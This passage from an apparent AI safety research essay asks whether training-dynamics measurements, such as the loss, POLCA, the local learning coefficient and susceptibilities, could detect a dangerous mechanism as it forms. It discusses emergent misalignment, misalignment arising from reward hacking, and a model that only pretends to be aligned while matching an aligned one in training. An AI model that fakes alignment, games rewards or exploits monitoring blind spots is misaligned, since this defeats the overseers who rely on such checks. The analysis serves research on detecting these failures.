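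Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested a smaller model every two steps, the finest spacing in any of these studies. When they trained it on harmful medical data, its tendency to make up facts jumped from step 2. A separate score for malice began to rise only at steps 14 to 16, and they describe that rise as more gradual. But the malice score had reached 47 out of 100 by step 20 with their strongest data. The runs lasted more than 400 steps, so much of this rise took about 1% of training and would have looked like a jump to a team that saved a checkpoint every 50 steps.

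Whether a change is sudden therefore depends on the timescale. Premise 1 requires only a change quick enough to stand out from whatever else is going on, not a discontinuity. Whether a change stands out depends on the spacing of checkpoints and the length of the run.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment with the loss on the fine-tuning data. In most cases misalignment rose smoothly as the loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules to see whether any would teach the narrow task without the broad harm, but none did so to any meaningful extent. With more than 200 test questions, runs with similar or lower loss differed by only about 2 to 5 points out of 100 in alignment. This is evidence against a separate event in which misalignment stops tracking ordinary learning. It is weaker evidence about how quickly misalignment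 forms, because they plotted misalignment against loss, not time. If the loss dropped suddenly, misalignment could change just as suddenly and the plot would still look smooth.

### Sudden only on some scales

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers score behaviour. Betley and colleagues have another AI model rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and count scores below 30 as misaligned. Rao and colleagues use the same cut-off. An answer's score could fall from 90 to 31 without affecting the misalignment rate, but a further fall to 29 would make it count as misaligned. If many scores fall gradually and cross 30 at about the same time, the rate jumps even though no answer's score changed abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 about AI capabilities that seemed to appear suddenly.

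Probabilities can make a steady change look sudden even without a cut-off. Suppose training raises the log-odds of a harmful answer at a constant rate, from −6 to +6. The probability of that answer rises from 0.2% to 12% in the first third of training, to 88% in the middle third, and to 99.8% in the last.

The probability is the better measure of when users are at risk, but the log-odds are better for finding when the mechanism began to form, because they start to move long before anyone sees a harmful answer. A null result on the probability scale during the first third of this run would be accurate, but it would be very poor evidence that nothing was forming.

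### Mechanisms built from existing parts

A dangerous mechanism might also form without a distinct step because most of it was already there. A toy calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a mechanism has two parts with strengths a and b, and works only to the extent that both are present, so that its overall strength is s = ab. Suppose also that training reduces the error (1 − s)²/2 by gradient descent. Each part then grows at a rate proportional to the strength of the other. If both start equally weak, the overall strength follows:

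ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

The solution is a sigmoid. The mechanism's strength stays near zero for a long period, because neither part is of much use without the other, and then rises in a step. From a starting strength of 0.0001, the mechanism takes about 4.6 units of time to reach half strength, but only about 2.2 to go from 10% to 90%.

If part b already exists at full strength and training only has to connect it, the equation becomes ds/dt = 1 − s. The rise from 10% to 90% takes as long as before, but no quiet period precedes it. In a real fine-tuning run, the rise would coincide with the initial burst of general adjustment, which Betley and colleagues saw in both their secure and insecure models. A researcher who saw the burst could reasonably take it for the normal start of fine-tuning.

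Several results suggest that emergent misalignment draws on what is already in the model. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning. This activity accounted for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmless the answers were afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned to begin with lost more alignment, which they interpreted as erosion of existing alignment rather than the development of something new. Park and colleagues suggest that their model began making things up quickly because it had learned to do so in pre-training and later safety training had only suppressed it. They did not test this hypothesis.

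A harmful trait can also build up over several phases of training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on coding problems where those cheats earned reward. They expected misalignment to appear when the models learned to cheat, but in two of the four it had already risen significantly after the document training. Monitoring only the reinforcement learning would have missed that increase.

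This evidence doesn't rule out dangerous mechanisms that a network has to build from scratch, and the toy calculation suggests that those would form suddenly. But a few dozen or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can bring out most of the harmful traits that researchers have been able to watch, so those traits probably rely on what the network learned in pre-training.

### Are there many small transitions?

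In the forum dispute over the 2023 agenda, the commenter who doubted that induction heads involve a true phase transition suggested that their curve is S-shaped because the mechanism has several components that must develop together, much as in the toy calculation. The researcher who co-wrote Chen and colleagues' paper agreed that such toy cases show sudden changes in training.

For premise 1, the cause of the curve matters less than its shape, because a monitor can detect an S-shaped change whatever produces it. The discussion of how common transitions are is more relevant. Defending the agenda, the same co-author proposed that transitions range from large to small. Induction heads are at the large end because they change how the whole network computes. Changes like those in Chen and colleagues' toy network, where a few features rearrange, are at the small end and probably happen in large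 models too. Researchers would find the large transitions first and need better tools and more computing power to find the small ones.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this picture reasonably well, though they concern losses on tokens, not mechanisms. But the reply defends premise 1 by weakening premise 2, which says that the transition would move the measured quantity by more than noise. If the transitions that matter for safety are small and hard to see, failing to see one is weak evidence that none occurred. The defender acknowledged a version of this problem: there might be a few obvious transitions, then a large gap in size, with everything relevant to alignment below it and too small for affordable methods to detect.

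### What remains of "no change"

If learning consists of very many small steps, some change is always under way in pre-training, and no null result is literally true. Wang and colleagues have published the loss histories of a million tokens, and at almost any moment in the run the loss on some of those tokens is falling. A report that "nothing changed" can then only mean that no change was large enough for the measurement to detect. A safety argument therefore has to show that none of the steps was dangerous, which depends on being able to tell a dangerous step from a harmless one.

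Even a tiny error rate per step can make a false alarm likely over a run with many steps. Suppose a run contains a million harmless steps, and researchers have an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly flagging each one as dangerous. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. To lower it to 20%, they would need an error rate of at most about one in 4.5 million harmless steps. They could do that by flagging only the most obvious cases, but they would then miss more of the dangerous steps.

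There are certainly fewer separate events than tokens, because one mechanism can lower the loss on many tokens at once, but nobody knows how many fewer. A short fine-tuning run should contain far fewer events, so researchers have a better chance of explaining all of them. However, several studies found that harmful traits rose without a clear step during fine-tuning, so a team that monitors fine-tuning should compare the model before and after as well as look for jumps. This comparison does not depend on premise 1, because it measures the total change, whether gradual or sudden.

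## What loss curves show and what they hide

Even if a dangerous mechanism forms within a short stretch of training, researchers will notice only if the change moves the quantity they measure by more than noise, as premise 2 requires. Whether a change in the loss exceeds noise depends mostly on how finely they divide the loss.

The average loss can reveal a transition that affects a lot of text. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and found that its loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, whatever the random seed. During this drop, some attention heads began to focus on words grammatically linked to the current word, such as a verb's object. The model then began to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones on a test called BLiMP. When the team penalised the attention pattern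 throughout training, neither the pattern nor the grammatical ability emerged.

Someone with only the loss curve would have seen a single event. They might have found the attention pattern, assumed it explained the whole fall, and missed the other change. This is a problem for any null result that relies on researchers having explained every movement in the curve.

### How averaging dilutes a rare pattern

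Grammar affects almost every sentence, but a dangerous mechanism may act on far less text. If a mechanism lowers the loss by s nats on a fraction p of tokens, the average loss falls by p × s. A mechanism that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a million therefore lowers the average by 0.000002 nats, although it makes the correct token about seven times as probable wherever it acts.

Sampling error alone can swamp a change this small. The loss varies widely between tokens, because some are almost certain from their context and others are nearly unpredictable. If the standard deviation is 3 nats, the standard error of an average over N independent tokens is 3/√N. To bring it down to 0.000002 nats, researchers would need:

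N = (3 / 0.000002)² ≈ 2.25 × 10¹²

That is over two trillion tokens, more than seven times the training text of Wang and colleagues' largest runs, and it would only reduce the standard error to the size of the effect. If a team instead measures loss on a billion tokens at each of two checkpoints, with a fresh sample each time, the standard error of the difference is about 0.00013 nats, or 67 times the effect. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect the mechanism about 5.2% of the time, so a null result would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.998.

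Measuring loss on the same tokens at both checkpoints makes the estimated difference more precise. A token that is hard to predict at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next, so most of this variation cancels when researchers subtract one loss from the other. The standard error then depends on how much the change in loss varies from token to token. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, reducing the standard error to 0.000002 nats takes about 60 billion tokens. If the checkpoints are close together and the standard deviation is 0.1 nats, it takes 2.5 billion.

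The average loss also changes because of everything else the model is learning, and more data cannot separate these effects. If ordinary learning lowers the average by 0.001 nats between two checkpoints, the mechanism's contribution is one five-hundredth of that. A researcher with unlimited tokens would know the total change exactly but still couldn't tell that the mechanism had contributed to it.

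### Following individual tokens

The loss on the affected token itself falls by the full 2 nats. Tracking tokens separately makes this drop visible, and Wang and colleagues found their stepwise curves this way. But the sample has to include the affected token. A random sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million pattern, and a sample of three million still has a 5% chance.

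Researchers also have to identify the token whose loss really fell. If changes in per-token loss between checkpoints follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the loss on about 32 tokens in a million will fall by 2 nats or more by chance, which makes a single real fall hard to find. A group of tokens whose losses fall together is much easier to detect. For 20 such tokens, the standard error of the average change is about 0.11 nats, so an average fall of 2 nats would be unmistakable. However, it is difficult to find out which tokens belong together without already knowing the mechanism.

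### Splitting the loss by direction

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a way to find such groups automatically. They also wanted to address the problem that predicting even a single token can depend on several skills. To get the tens digit of 257 + 168 = 425, for example, a model must add 5 and 6 and also carry 1 from the units. If it learns these skills at different times, the loss on that digit mixes their effects.

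Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), splits each token's change in loss into contributions from movement in different directions through weight space.

Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions by computing the Hessian of the loss at a series of checkpoints. The Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss surface curves, and its leading eigenvector is the direction of greatest curvature. At each checkpoint, they add the most sharply curved direction at right angles to those they already have. They then discard any direction along which the average loss did not fall over the whole run, because the weights only swing back and forth along some of these directions.

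For a token x, a direction b and weights θ_t at checkpoint t, the contribution to the change in loss is:

contribution ≈ [b · ∇L(x; θ_t)] × [b · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t)] + curvature term

The first bracket is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. The curvature term corrects for the bend in the loss surface and made little difference in practice. Summing the contributions over time gives each token a separate loss curve for each direction.

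For each direction, they then drop the tokens whose loss rose along it and use a clustering algorithm to group the remaining curves by shape. For each cluster, they find the step at which the curves bend most sharply. If this step comes, on average, after the ordinary loss has levelled off, they call the bend a hidden breakthrough.

The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering on the ordinary loss curves (the "exact loss") separated the digits by position but did not isolate carrying. At best, 51.4% of the tokens in a cluster involved a carry, and no cluster had a hidden breakthrough. With POLCA, the best cluster reached 97.3%, and 35.5% of clusters had hidden breakthroughs. For an older method that splits the loss by individual weights, the figures were 79.2% and 1.9%.

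These results are good evidence that the exact loss concealed the carrying skill, but the 35.5% figure should be interpreted with some care. The formula finds a sharpest bend in every curve, even one that declines gently, so its result is better evidence of a late change than of a sudden one. The figure also depends on which directions are used. With random directions, there was still a cluster in which 90.2% of tokens involved a carry, but only 3.1% of clusters had hidden breakthroughs.

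Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where nobody knew in advance which skills to expect. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some clusters changed suddenly along a direction while their exact loss stayed smooth. Along one direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that restate the noun before them, as in "my brother, a doctor", and rose for similar phrases in lists. Opposite movements like these partly cancel in an average, so a mechanism's side effects can make it harder to detect from the average loss.

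The method has only been practical on small models so far. Finding Hessian directions for large models takes a lot of compute, and POLCA needs frequent checkpoints, at least every 20 steps for the arithmetic model and every 200 for the Wikipedia model. Kangaslahti and colleagues also regard the best choice of directions as an open question, since a single direction may mix several concepts.

POLCA can also miss rare patterns. The Wikipedia sample had 12,600 tokens, and the clustering settings required at least 300 tokens per cluster. For a pattern that occurs once in a million tokens, a sample would have to be about 300 million tokens long to contain 300 occurrences. With these settings, POLCA could not have found the mechanism in the dilution example, even though it detects changes that per-token loss does not show.

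The null result from the exact loss accurately reflected what that method could detect in the arithmetic model. Researchers overturned it only by splitting the same loss more finely, and nothing in the exact curves would have indicated that they needed to. In the likelihood ratio, late breakthroughs like these belonged to the coarser method's blind share. POLCA presumably has a blind share too, which a still finer method might reveal.

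### Progress while the loss is flat

A mechanism can also build up for some time without lowering the loss. The standard example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does badly on held-out examples until much later, when its accuracy on them rises steeply. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They then examined the trained network's internals and found that it converts numbers into rotations at five key frequencies and adds them by combining the rotations.

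This let them define two new measures. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the network's output, so it shows how well the general method works alone. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and shows how well the network does on its training data without them. For the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, the network memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, ordinary training and test loss stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose. This indicates that the general method was forming. Test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as the network shed its memorised answers. A null result from either ordinary loss would therefore have been misleading for about 8,000 epochs.

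Nanda and colleagues point out that their measures are specific to small networks and this one task. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Halfway through the plateau, nobody would have known which frequencies to examine.

Later work found a case where even these measures give almost no warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained a network to tell whether two numbers have the same parity. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. At many points on the plateau, they also copied the network, raised or lowered its weight decay (a steady pressure that shrinks the weights) for 500 epochs, restored the old setting, and recorded when the copy generalised. For copies made early on the plateau, the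 size of the change had no stable relationship with the timing. For later copies, the higher the weight decay, the sooner the copy generalised. This pattern was present roughly 4,000 epochs before the original network reached 90% test accuracy.

The pattern is evidence that training had entered a new regime, but it does not establish that part of the final mechanism already existed. Lin and Wang also selected runs with a long plateau and a clean rise, and only 105 of 1,000 runs had both. The method is also resource-intensive, because mapping one run took 3,310 copies. Still, an active test detected a change, while passive measurements detected nothing for most of the plateau.

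In grokking, the held-out loss eventually falls, but the training loss need not fall at all. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) demonstrated this with 20 small networks that learned addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window fixed in advance, every network classified all its training examples correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on held-out examples rose from zero to above 90%. The networks' internal features improved before their answers did. A separate output layer, fitted only to the training examples, reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500, more than 3,000 updates before the networks themselves did.

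Once a network gets every training answer right, the training loss measures only its confidence, which can stay level while its features change. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan proved that this can happen in networks with one hidden layer, from specially constructed starting weights. In a one-block transformer, the training loss rose by a median of 33% while held-out accuracy climbed. A flat training loss is therefore compatible with a great deal of learning, but the researchers had to tune their settings to get these results, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

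Grokking may be unusual. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that test curves closely follow training curves in typical large-scale training, and that grokking often looks striking because of the choice of metric. There is some evidence of similar delays in language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that different groups of data go through "local grokking" at different times, and that generalization can keep changing after the loss has levelled off. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) that this work tested the models only after further fine-tuning, so the effects may not come from pre-training alone.

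In their own experiment, they trained models with 35 to 130 million weights and sorted BLiMP sentence pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five grammatical patterns, the models generally reached 80% accuracy on the seen phrases earlier than on the unseen ones. A sixth pattern showed no such delay, and the team left it out of the main analysis. For most of the five, the loss on the unseen phrases fell substantially during the delay. This is more encouraging for premise 2, because the change was visible in the loss when researchers measured it on the right tokens.

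### Different mechanisms with the same loss

Finer measurement of the loss cannot help if the loss contains no difference to find. Suppose mechanisms A and B give the same probabilities for every token in the measured data. Then, for every such token x:

L(x; A) = L(x; B)

If A and B behave identically on the data, replacing A with B during training leaves the network's loss on every token unchanged. A larger sample of the same kind of data would help with dilution, but it won't help here. Researchers need data on which A and B disagree. Hoogland's two models, one aligned and one only pretending to be, are such a pair as long as they behave identically in training. POLCA might detect the swap if movements in different directions raised and lowered the loss by equal amounts. But in a network that already fits its data almost perfectly, the slopes of the loss are close to zero, and so are the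 contributions POLCA calculates from them.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using examples that deliberately fit two different rules. Every positive example had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a properly nested order, and every negative example had neither property. A network could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. But on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

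A small group of networks followed neither rule and classified these unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. That method gets half of the ordinary negative examples wrong, so the networks cannot have been relying on it for ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks picked it up early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar data. A dangerous mechanism that likewise had no detectable effect on familiar data could pass any test that used only such data and still determine a network's answers elsewhere.

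Two networks can give the same answers with different confidence, so equal accuracy doesn't imply equal loss. But *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), which used the same task, describes both the counting and the nesting rule as achieving perfect loss on the training data. Which rule a network learned depended partly on its random seed. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, this is part of a wider pattern in which random variation between runs produces distinct clusters of behaviour, with different internal mechanisms, near the point where an ability emerges. So a team can't assume that a mechanism is absent from one run just because it was absent from another with the same loss curve.

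The networks differed internally in ways that researchers could measure on ordinary strings. Networks with attention heads that tracked the nesting usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, so Li and colleagues could often predict a network's behaviour from its internals. This worked even though some of these heads suppressed the rule.

Singular learning theory suggests another difference to look for. For solutions A and B with losses L_A and L_B and local learning coefficients λ_A and λ_B, Wang and Murfet give the approximate odds that the idealised Bayesian learner assigns after n examples:

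log(odds of A over B) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

If the losses are equal, the first term disappears and the learner's preference depends on the LLC. With a million examples and a difference of 1 in the LLC, the learner favours the simpler solution by roughly a million to one. Swapping one mechanism for another can therefore change the LLC without changing the loss, if the two differ in complexity. That ordinary training shares this preference is still a hypothesis, but Wang and Murfet found some support for it. They reweighted the bracket data to raise the LLC of one rule, and more of the retrained networks learned the other rule.

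## The local learning coefficient and susceptibilities, and the smallest pattern they register

The local learning coefficient (LLC) and susceptibilities both depend on the shape of the loss surface around a network's weights, so they could satisfy premise 2 in some cases where the loss cannot. But researchers calculate both from losses, usually averaged over a lot of text, which limits how small a pattern they can register.

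### Complexity as a volume

Suppose a network's weights, w*, are at a low point of the loss surface. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*, and call the volume they fill V(ε). This volume shrinks as ε shrinks, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that sets how fast. Leaving out a logarithmic factor:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

If the loss rises with the square of a single weight, the low-loss weights fill an interval of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If all d weights of a network behave like this, λ is d/2. Real networks usually have a lower LLC, because their weights can move in some directions without affecting the loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of two weights, u and v, with a loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss,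 so the low-loss region is a strip. The strip's area shrinks in proportion to √ε, so λ is still 1/2 even though there are two weights. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance adds only 1/4 to λ, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in millions of dimensions. Researchers instead disturb the weights at random and record how much the loss rises. They draw weights w from a distribution that favours low loss and closeness to w*:

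p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here n is the number of examples. The inverse temperature, β, sets how strongly the distribution avoids high losses, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate of the LLC is then:

λ̂ = nβ[E L(w) − L(w*)]

E L(w) is the average loss over the draws. The simplest case, in which the loss rises quadratically in k directions and the pull towards w* is negligible, shows why this works. Each direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), however steep it is, because the draws spread out further in directions where the loss rises more slowly. Multiplying the total increase by nβ gives k/2, which is the LLC.

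The usual way to produce the draws is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w* and repeats a small step, with step size η:

Δw = (η/2)[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

The first term moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss, the second pulls them back towards w*, and random noise with variance η keeps them from settling. As in ordinary training, each step uses only a small batch of data, so the method is practical for fairly large networks.

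### Complexity can change when a loss does not

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied two solutions with similar losses in transformers with 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence contained 16 noisy examples of a linear relationship taken from a fixed set. A network could memorise the set or learn a general method that also worked for new relationships.

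When the set had between 16 and 128 members, the networks first approached the general method and then shifted to memorisation. Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off between loss and complexity in singular learning theory. Memorising gives a slightly lower loss but has a higher LLC, so the idealised Bayesian learner prefers it only once there are enough examples. For example, with a loss difference of 0.001 and an LLC difference of 10, the preference would switch to memorising at about 117,000 examples. The measured LLCs broadly fit this account. The memorising networks' LLC increased with the size of the set and overtook that of the general method at roughly the sizes where the detour began.

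This is evidence that the LLC can distinguish solutions with nearly equal loss. It does not directly show that the LLC changes while performance is stable, because Carroll and colleagues estimated it only for fully trained networks. They describe grokking as a move to a simpler solution with equal loss, which is the case where one would most expect the LLC to show a change that the training loss does not. But they add that their simple trade-off cannot explain a fall in complexity without further terms from the theory.

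A smaller experiment did track the LLC during training. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer network with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. The LLC rose quickly while the network learned to sort, then stayed fairly level while both heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the range between them, and the LLC fell. The loss on ordinary lists also fell, so it would have revealed this change too. But the loss on lists with more closely spaced numbers did not fall, and a researcher tracking only that loss would have reported a null. The LLC also added some information to the ordinary loss by indicating that the network was becoming simpler as it improved.

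The LLC can miss changes that cancel out, because it summarises a whole network in one number. If one mechanism's complexity falls by 3 while a new mechanism adds 3, the total stays the same. Researchers can reduce this problem by estimating a separate LLC for each component, letting only that component's weights vary and freezing the rest.

### How a component responds to a change in the data

Susceptibilities extend this idea by measuring how each component responds to particular data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted them from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how much a material's magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. In the adapted version, the network corresponds to the material and a small shift in the data to the field.

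Let φ be the rise in loss, L(w) − L(w*), when only the weights of one component vary. Let ΔL be the loss on the shifted data minus the loss on the original data. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes as the data shift, divided by nβ, and it equals:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance uses weights drawn for the original data, so researchers only have to evaluate more losses for each shift, without drawing new weights.

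The shift can be as small as giving extra weight to one token y in one context x. If ℓ is the loss on that token, its per-token susceptibility is:

χ(x, y) = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The sign is informative once researchers subtract each component's average. A negative value means that changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less likely, so the component probably helps predict y. A positive value means that such changes tend to make y more likely, so the component was probably suppressing it. In theory, averaging the per-token values over a dataset gives that dataset's susceptibility. Baker and colleagues compared the two across heads and datasets and found a correlation of 0.958 and a slope of 9.79, compared with the slope of 10 expected from their procedure.

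### An induction circuit in 0.39% of the variance

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, including code, patents and legal opinions, and put the per-token susceptibilities into a response matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation.

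| Principal component | First layer | Second layer | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word boundaries |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets |

The first component was nearly the same for every head. Some of this similarity may come from the estimator, which includes a term that varies by token but differs between heads only by a scaling factor. In four networks trained from different random starts, the second component separated the heads in the induction circuit, which researchers had already identified by other means, from all the other heads. The third was more loosely connected with heads that match brackets.

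An analyst who kept only enough components to explain 99% of the variance in the second layer would have discarded the induction circuit, even though its formation is one of the most conspicuous events in a small transformer's training. A null result based on the dominant response would therefore be poor evidence. Later work has accounted for this. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) removed the shared component before searching for groups of related tokens, and Wang and Murfet used the second component to choose training data that sped up or delayed the induction circuit.

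It helped that Baker and colleagues knew which heads to look for. Someone searching for an unknown mechanism would have to decide whether a component with 0.39% of the variance was structure or noise. The team repeated the analysis with ten fresh samples of tokens and got similar components, so they are unlikely to be an accident of which tokens were chosen. Errors in the SGLD draws are harder to rule out. Successive draws are correlated, averaging over several runs of the sampler only partly solves this, and researchers don't understand well how the sampler's settings affect the results. Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality their main limitation.

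They also found that a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with its loss or with the change in its loss when they removed the head. This suggests that susceptibilities contain information that the other two measures don't, though pure noise would be uncorrelated with them too. The recovery of the induction circuit is better evidence that susceptibilities aren't just noise.

### Responses that cancel out

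Averaging can hide effects in susceptibilities much as it does in loss. On a sample of about 163,000 tokens of code, one head's positive per-token susceptibilities summed to 171,561 and its negative ones to −145,342. On ordinary web pages, the sums were 128,026 and −130,095. The head therefore responded strongly to both kinds of text, but its positive and negative responses to web pages almost cancelled, leaving a net response about one-thirteenth as large as for code.

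Baker and colleagues compare this to the near-zero electric charge of everyday objects, which contain large amounts of both positive and negative charge. They also note that web pages make up about 18% of the training text. A shift towards data that resemble the original should produce little net response in any head. A susceptibility near zero for a whole dataset is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing with that data. A team that wants to report a null result should examine the per-token values first.

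### A limit on what LLC estimates can resolve

Even without cancellation, a pattern may be too small to affect the LLC estimate. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, removing small patterns from the data hardly changes the estimate.

They define a pattern using an imaginary table with a column for every possible context and a row for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation in that context. Singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simpler tables, called modes, each with a strength. In their samples of real text, one of the stronger modes links contexts such as "in order" and "in response" to the continuation "to".

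The simplest mode is a pair of words that occur only together, with the first always preceding the second. Its strength is the square root of the pair's probability. A pair that occurs once in 10,000 positions has a strength of 0.01, and one that occurs once in 100 million has a strength of 0.0001.

Chen and Murfet then choose a cutoff, discard every mode weaker than that, and find the closest probability distribution that the remaining modes can express. They call this the effective distribution. With a cutoff of 0.001, it would keep the first pair and lose the second. Let L_eff be the loss on the effective distribution. The theorem needs two insensitivity conditions, which must hold at all the weights the sampler visits:

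- Gradient-insensitivity: ‖∇L(w) − ∇L_eff(w)‖ < A
- Log-probability-insensitivity: |L(w) − L_eff(w)| < B

In other words, discarding the small modes must barely change the direction in which training would push the weights, and it must barely change the loss. If both conditions hold and there are enough data, then the LLC estimates for the original and the effective distributions will, with high probability, differ by less than:

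nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

This version of the bound assumes a constant step size and omits some error terms that can be made arbitrarily small. Q limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move, and M limits how fast the gradient can change. Experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a public language model with 6.9 billion parameters, used nβ = 10 and γ = 300, and Chen and Murfet consider a Q below 10 reasonable. If Q is 10, M is 20, and A and B are both 0.01, the bound is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The estimate would then be almost the same whether or not the small modes were in the data.

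### Three gaps between the theorem and a null signal

The theorem might seem to prove that LLC estimates cannot detect rare mechanisms. It doesn't go that far.

One gap is the smoothness condition: the bound holds only if nβM is less than γ, so at the Pythia-6.9B settings M must be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of M for large transformers. The nearest they found was for an image network with 270,000 parameters, whose loss surface had a maximum curvature of about 150. At that value the theorem would give no bound, leaving open whether small patterns are detectable. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit on M to 120, the same order of magnitude as the image network's curvature.

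Such a change makes the estimate less informative, however. A formula that Ji and colleagues give for quadratic losses implies that a direction with curvature μ contributes the following amount to the estimate:

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

Each such direction would contribute 1/2 without any pull towards w*, but contributes less than 1/4 if nβM is less than γ. The theorem therefore applies only when the pull towards w* outweighs the loss in every direction, and an estimate made under those conditions is far from the quantity that defines the LLC.

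Another gap is that gradient-insensitivity may not hold once a network has learned the pattern. Chen and Murfet sum up the idea behind the condition as "can't learn". A network may lack the capacity to memorise every rare word pair, or it may first have to learn coarser distinctions, and in either case training barely pushes it towards the missing pattern. But a safety team is worried about patterns that have already led to a mechanism. For these, disturbing the network's weights can spoil the prediction and produce a substantial gradient, so the condition needs checking again.

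Chen and Murfet use the result in a way that fits this reading. The theory requires w* to be a minimum of the loss, but a language model that is still learning is probably not at one. They suggest that LLC estimation works anyway because it measures the loss on the modes the model has already learned, and the weights may well be at a minimum of that loss.

The remaining gap is probably the most important for null signals. The theorem compares two data distributions at one set of weights, whereas a developmental signal compares the weights before and after a mechanism forms, on one data distribution. Forming a mechanism for a rare pattern might change weights that the network also uses for common text, which could alter the LLC even if deleting the rare pattern from the data would not.

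### Rare patterns and noisy estimates

There is still good reason to doubt that an LLC estimate would reveal a very rare mechanism. Suppose a learned pattern affects a fraction p of tokens, and disturbing the weights raises the loss on those tokens by r nats on average. The pattern then adds nβ × p × r to the estimate. If nβ is 10, p is one in a million and r is 5, it adds 0.00005.

The noise would usually be far larger. For a quadratic loss with no pull towards w*, the value of nβ[L(w) − L(w*)] varies from draw to draw with a variance equal to λ. If λ is 100, then 800 independent draws give a standard error of √(100/800), or about 0.35. Reducing the standard error to 0.00005 would take:

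N = 100 / 0.00005² = 4 × 10¹⁰

That is 40 billion independent draws, and SGLD would need more because its draws are correlated. A mechanism that changed the LLC by 2 would be fairly easy to detect with 800 independent draws at each checkpoint, since the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.5. The LLC is much better suited to finding changes in how a network handles common text than to finding a small addition that matters only on rare text. A rare mechanism falls in this method's blind share unless it also disturbs the weights used for common text.

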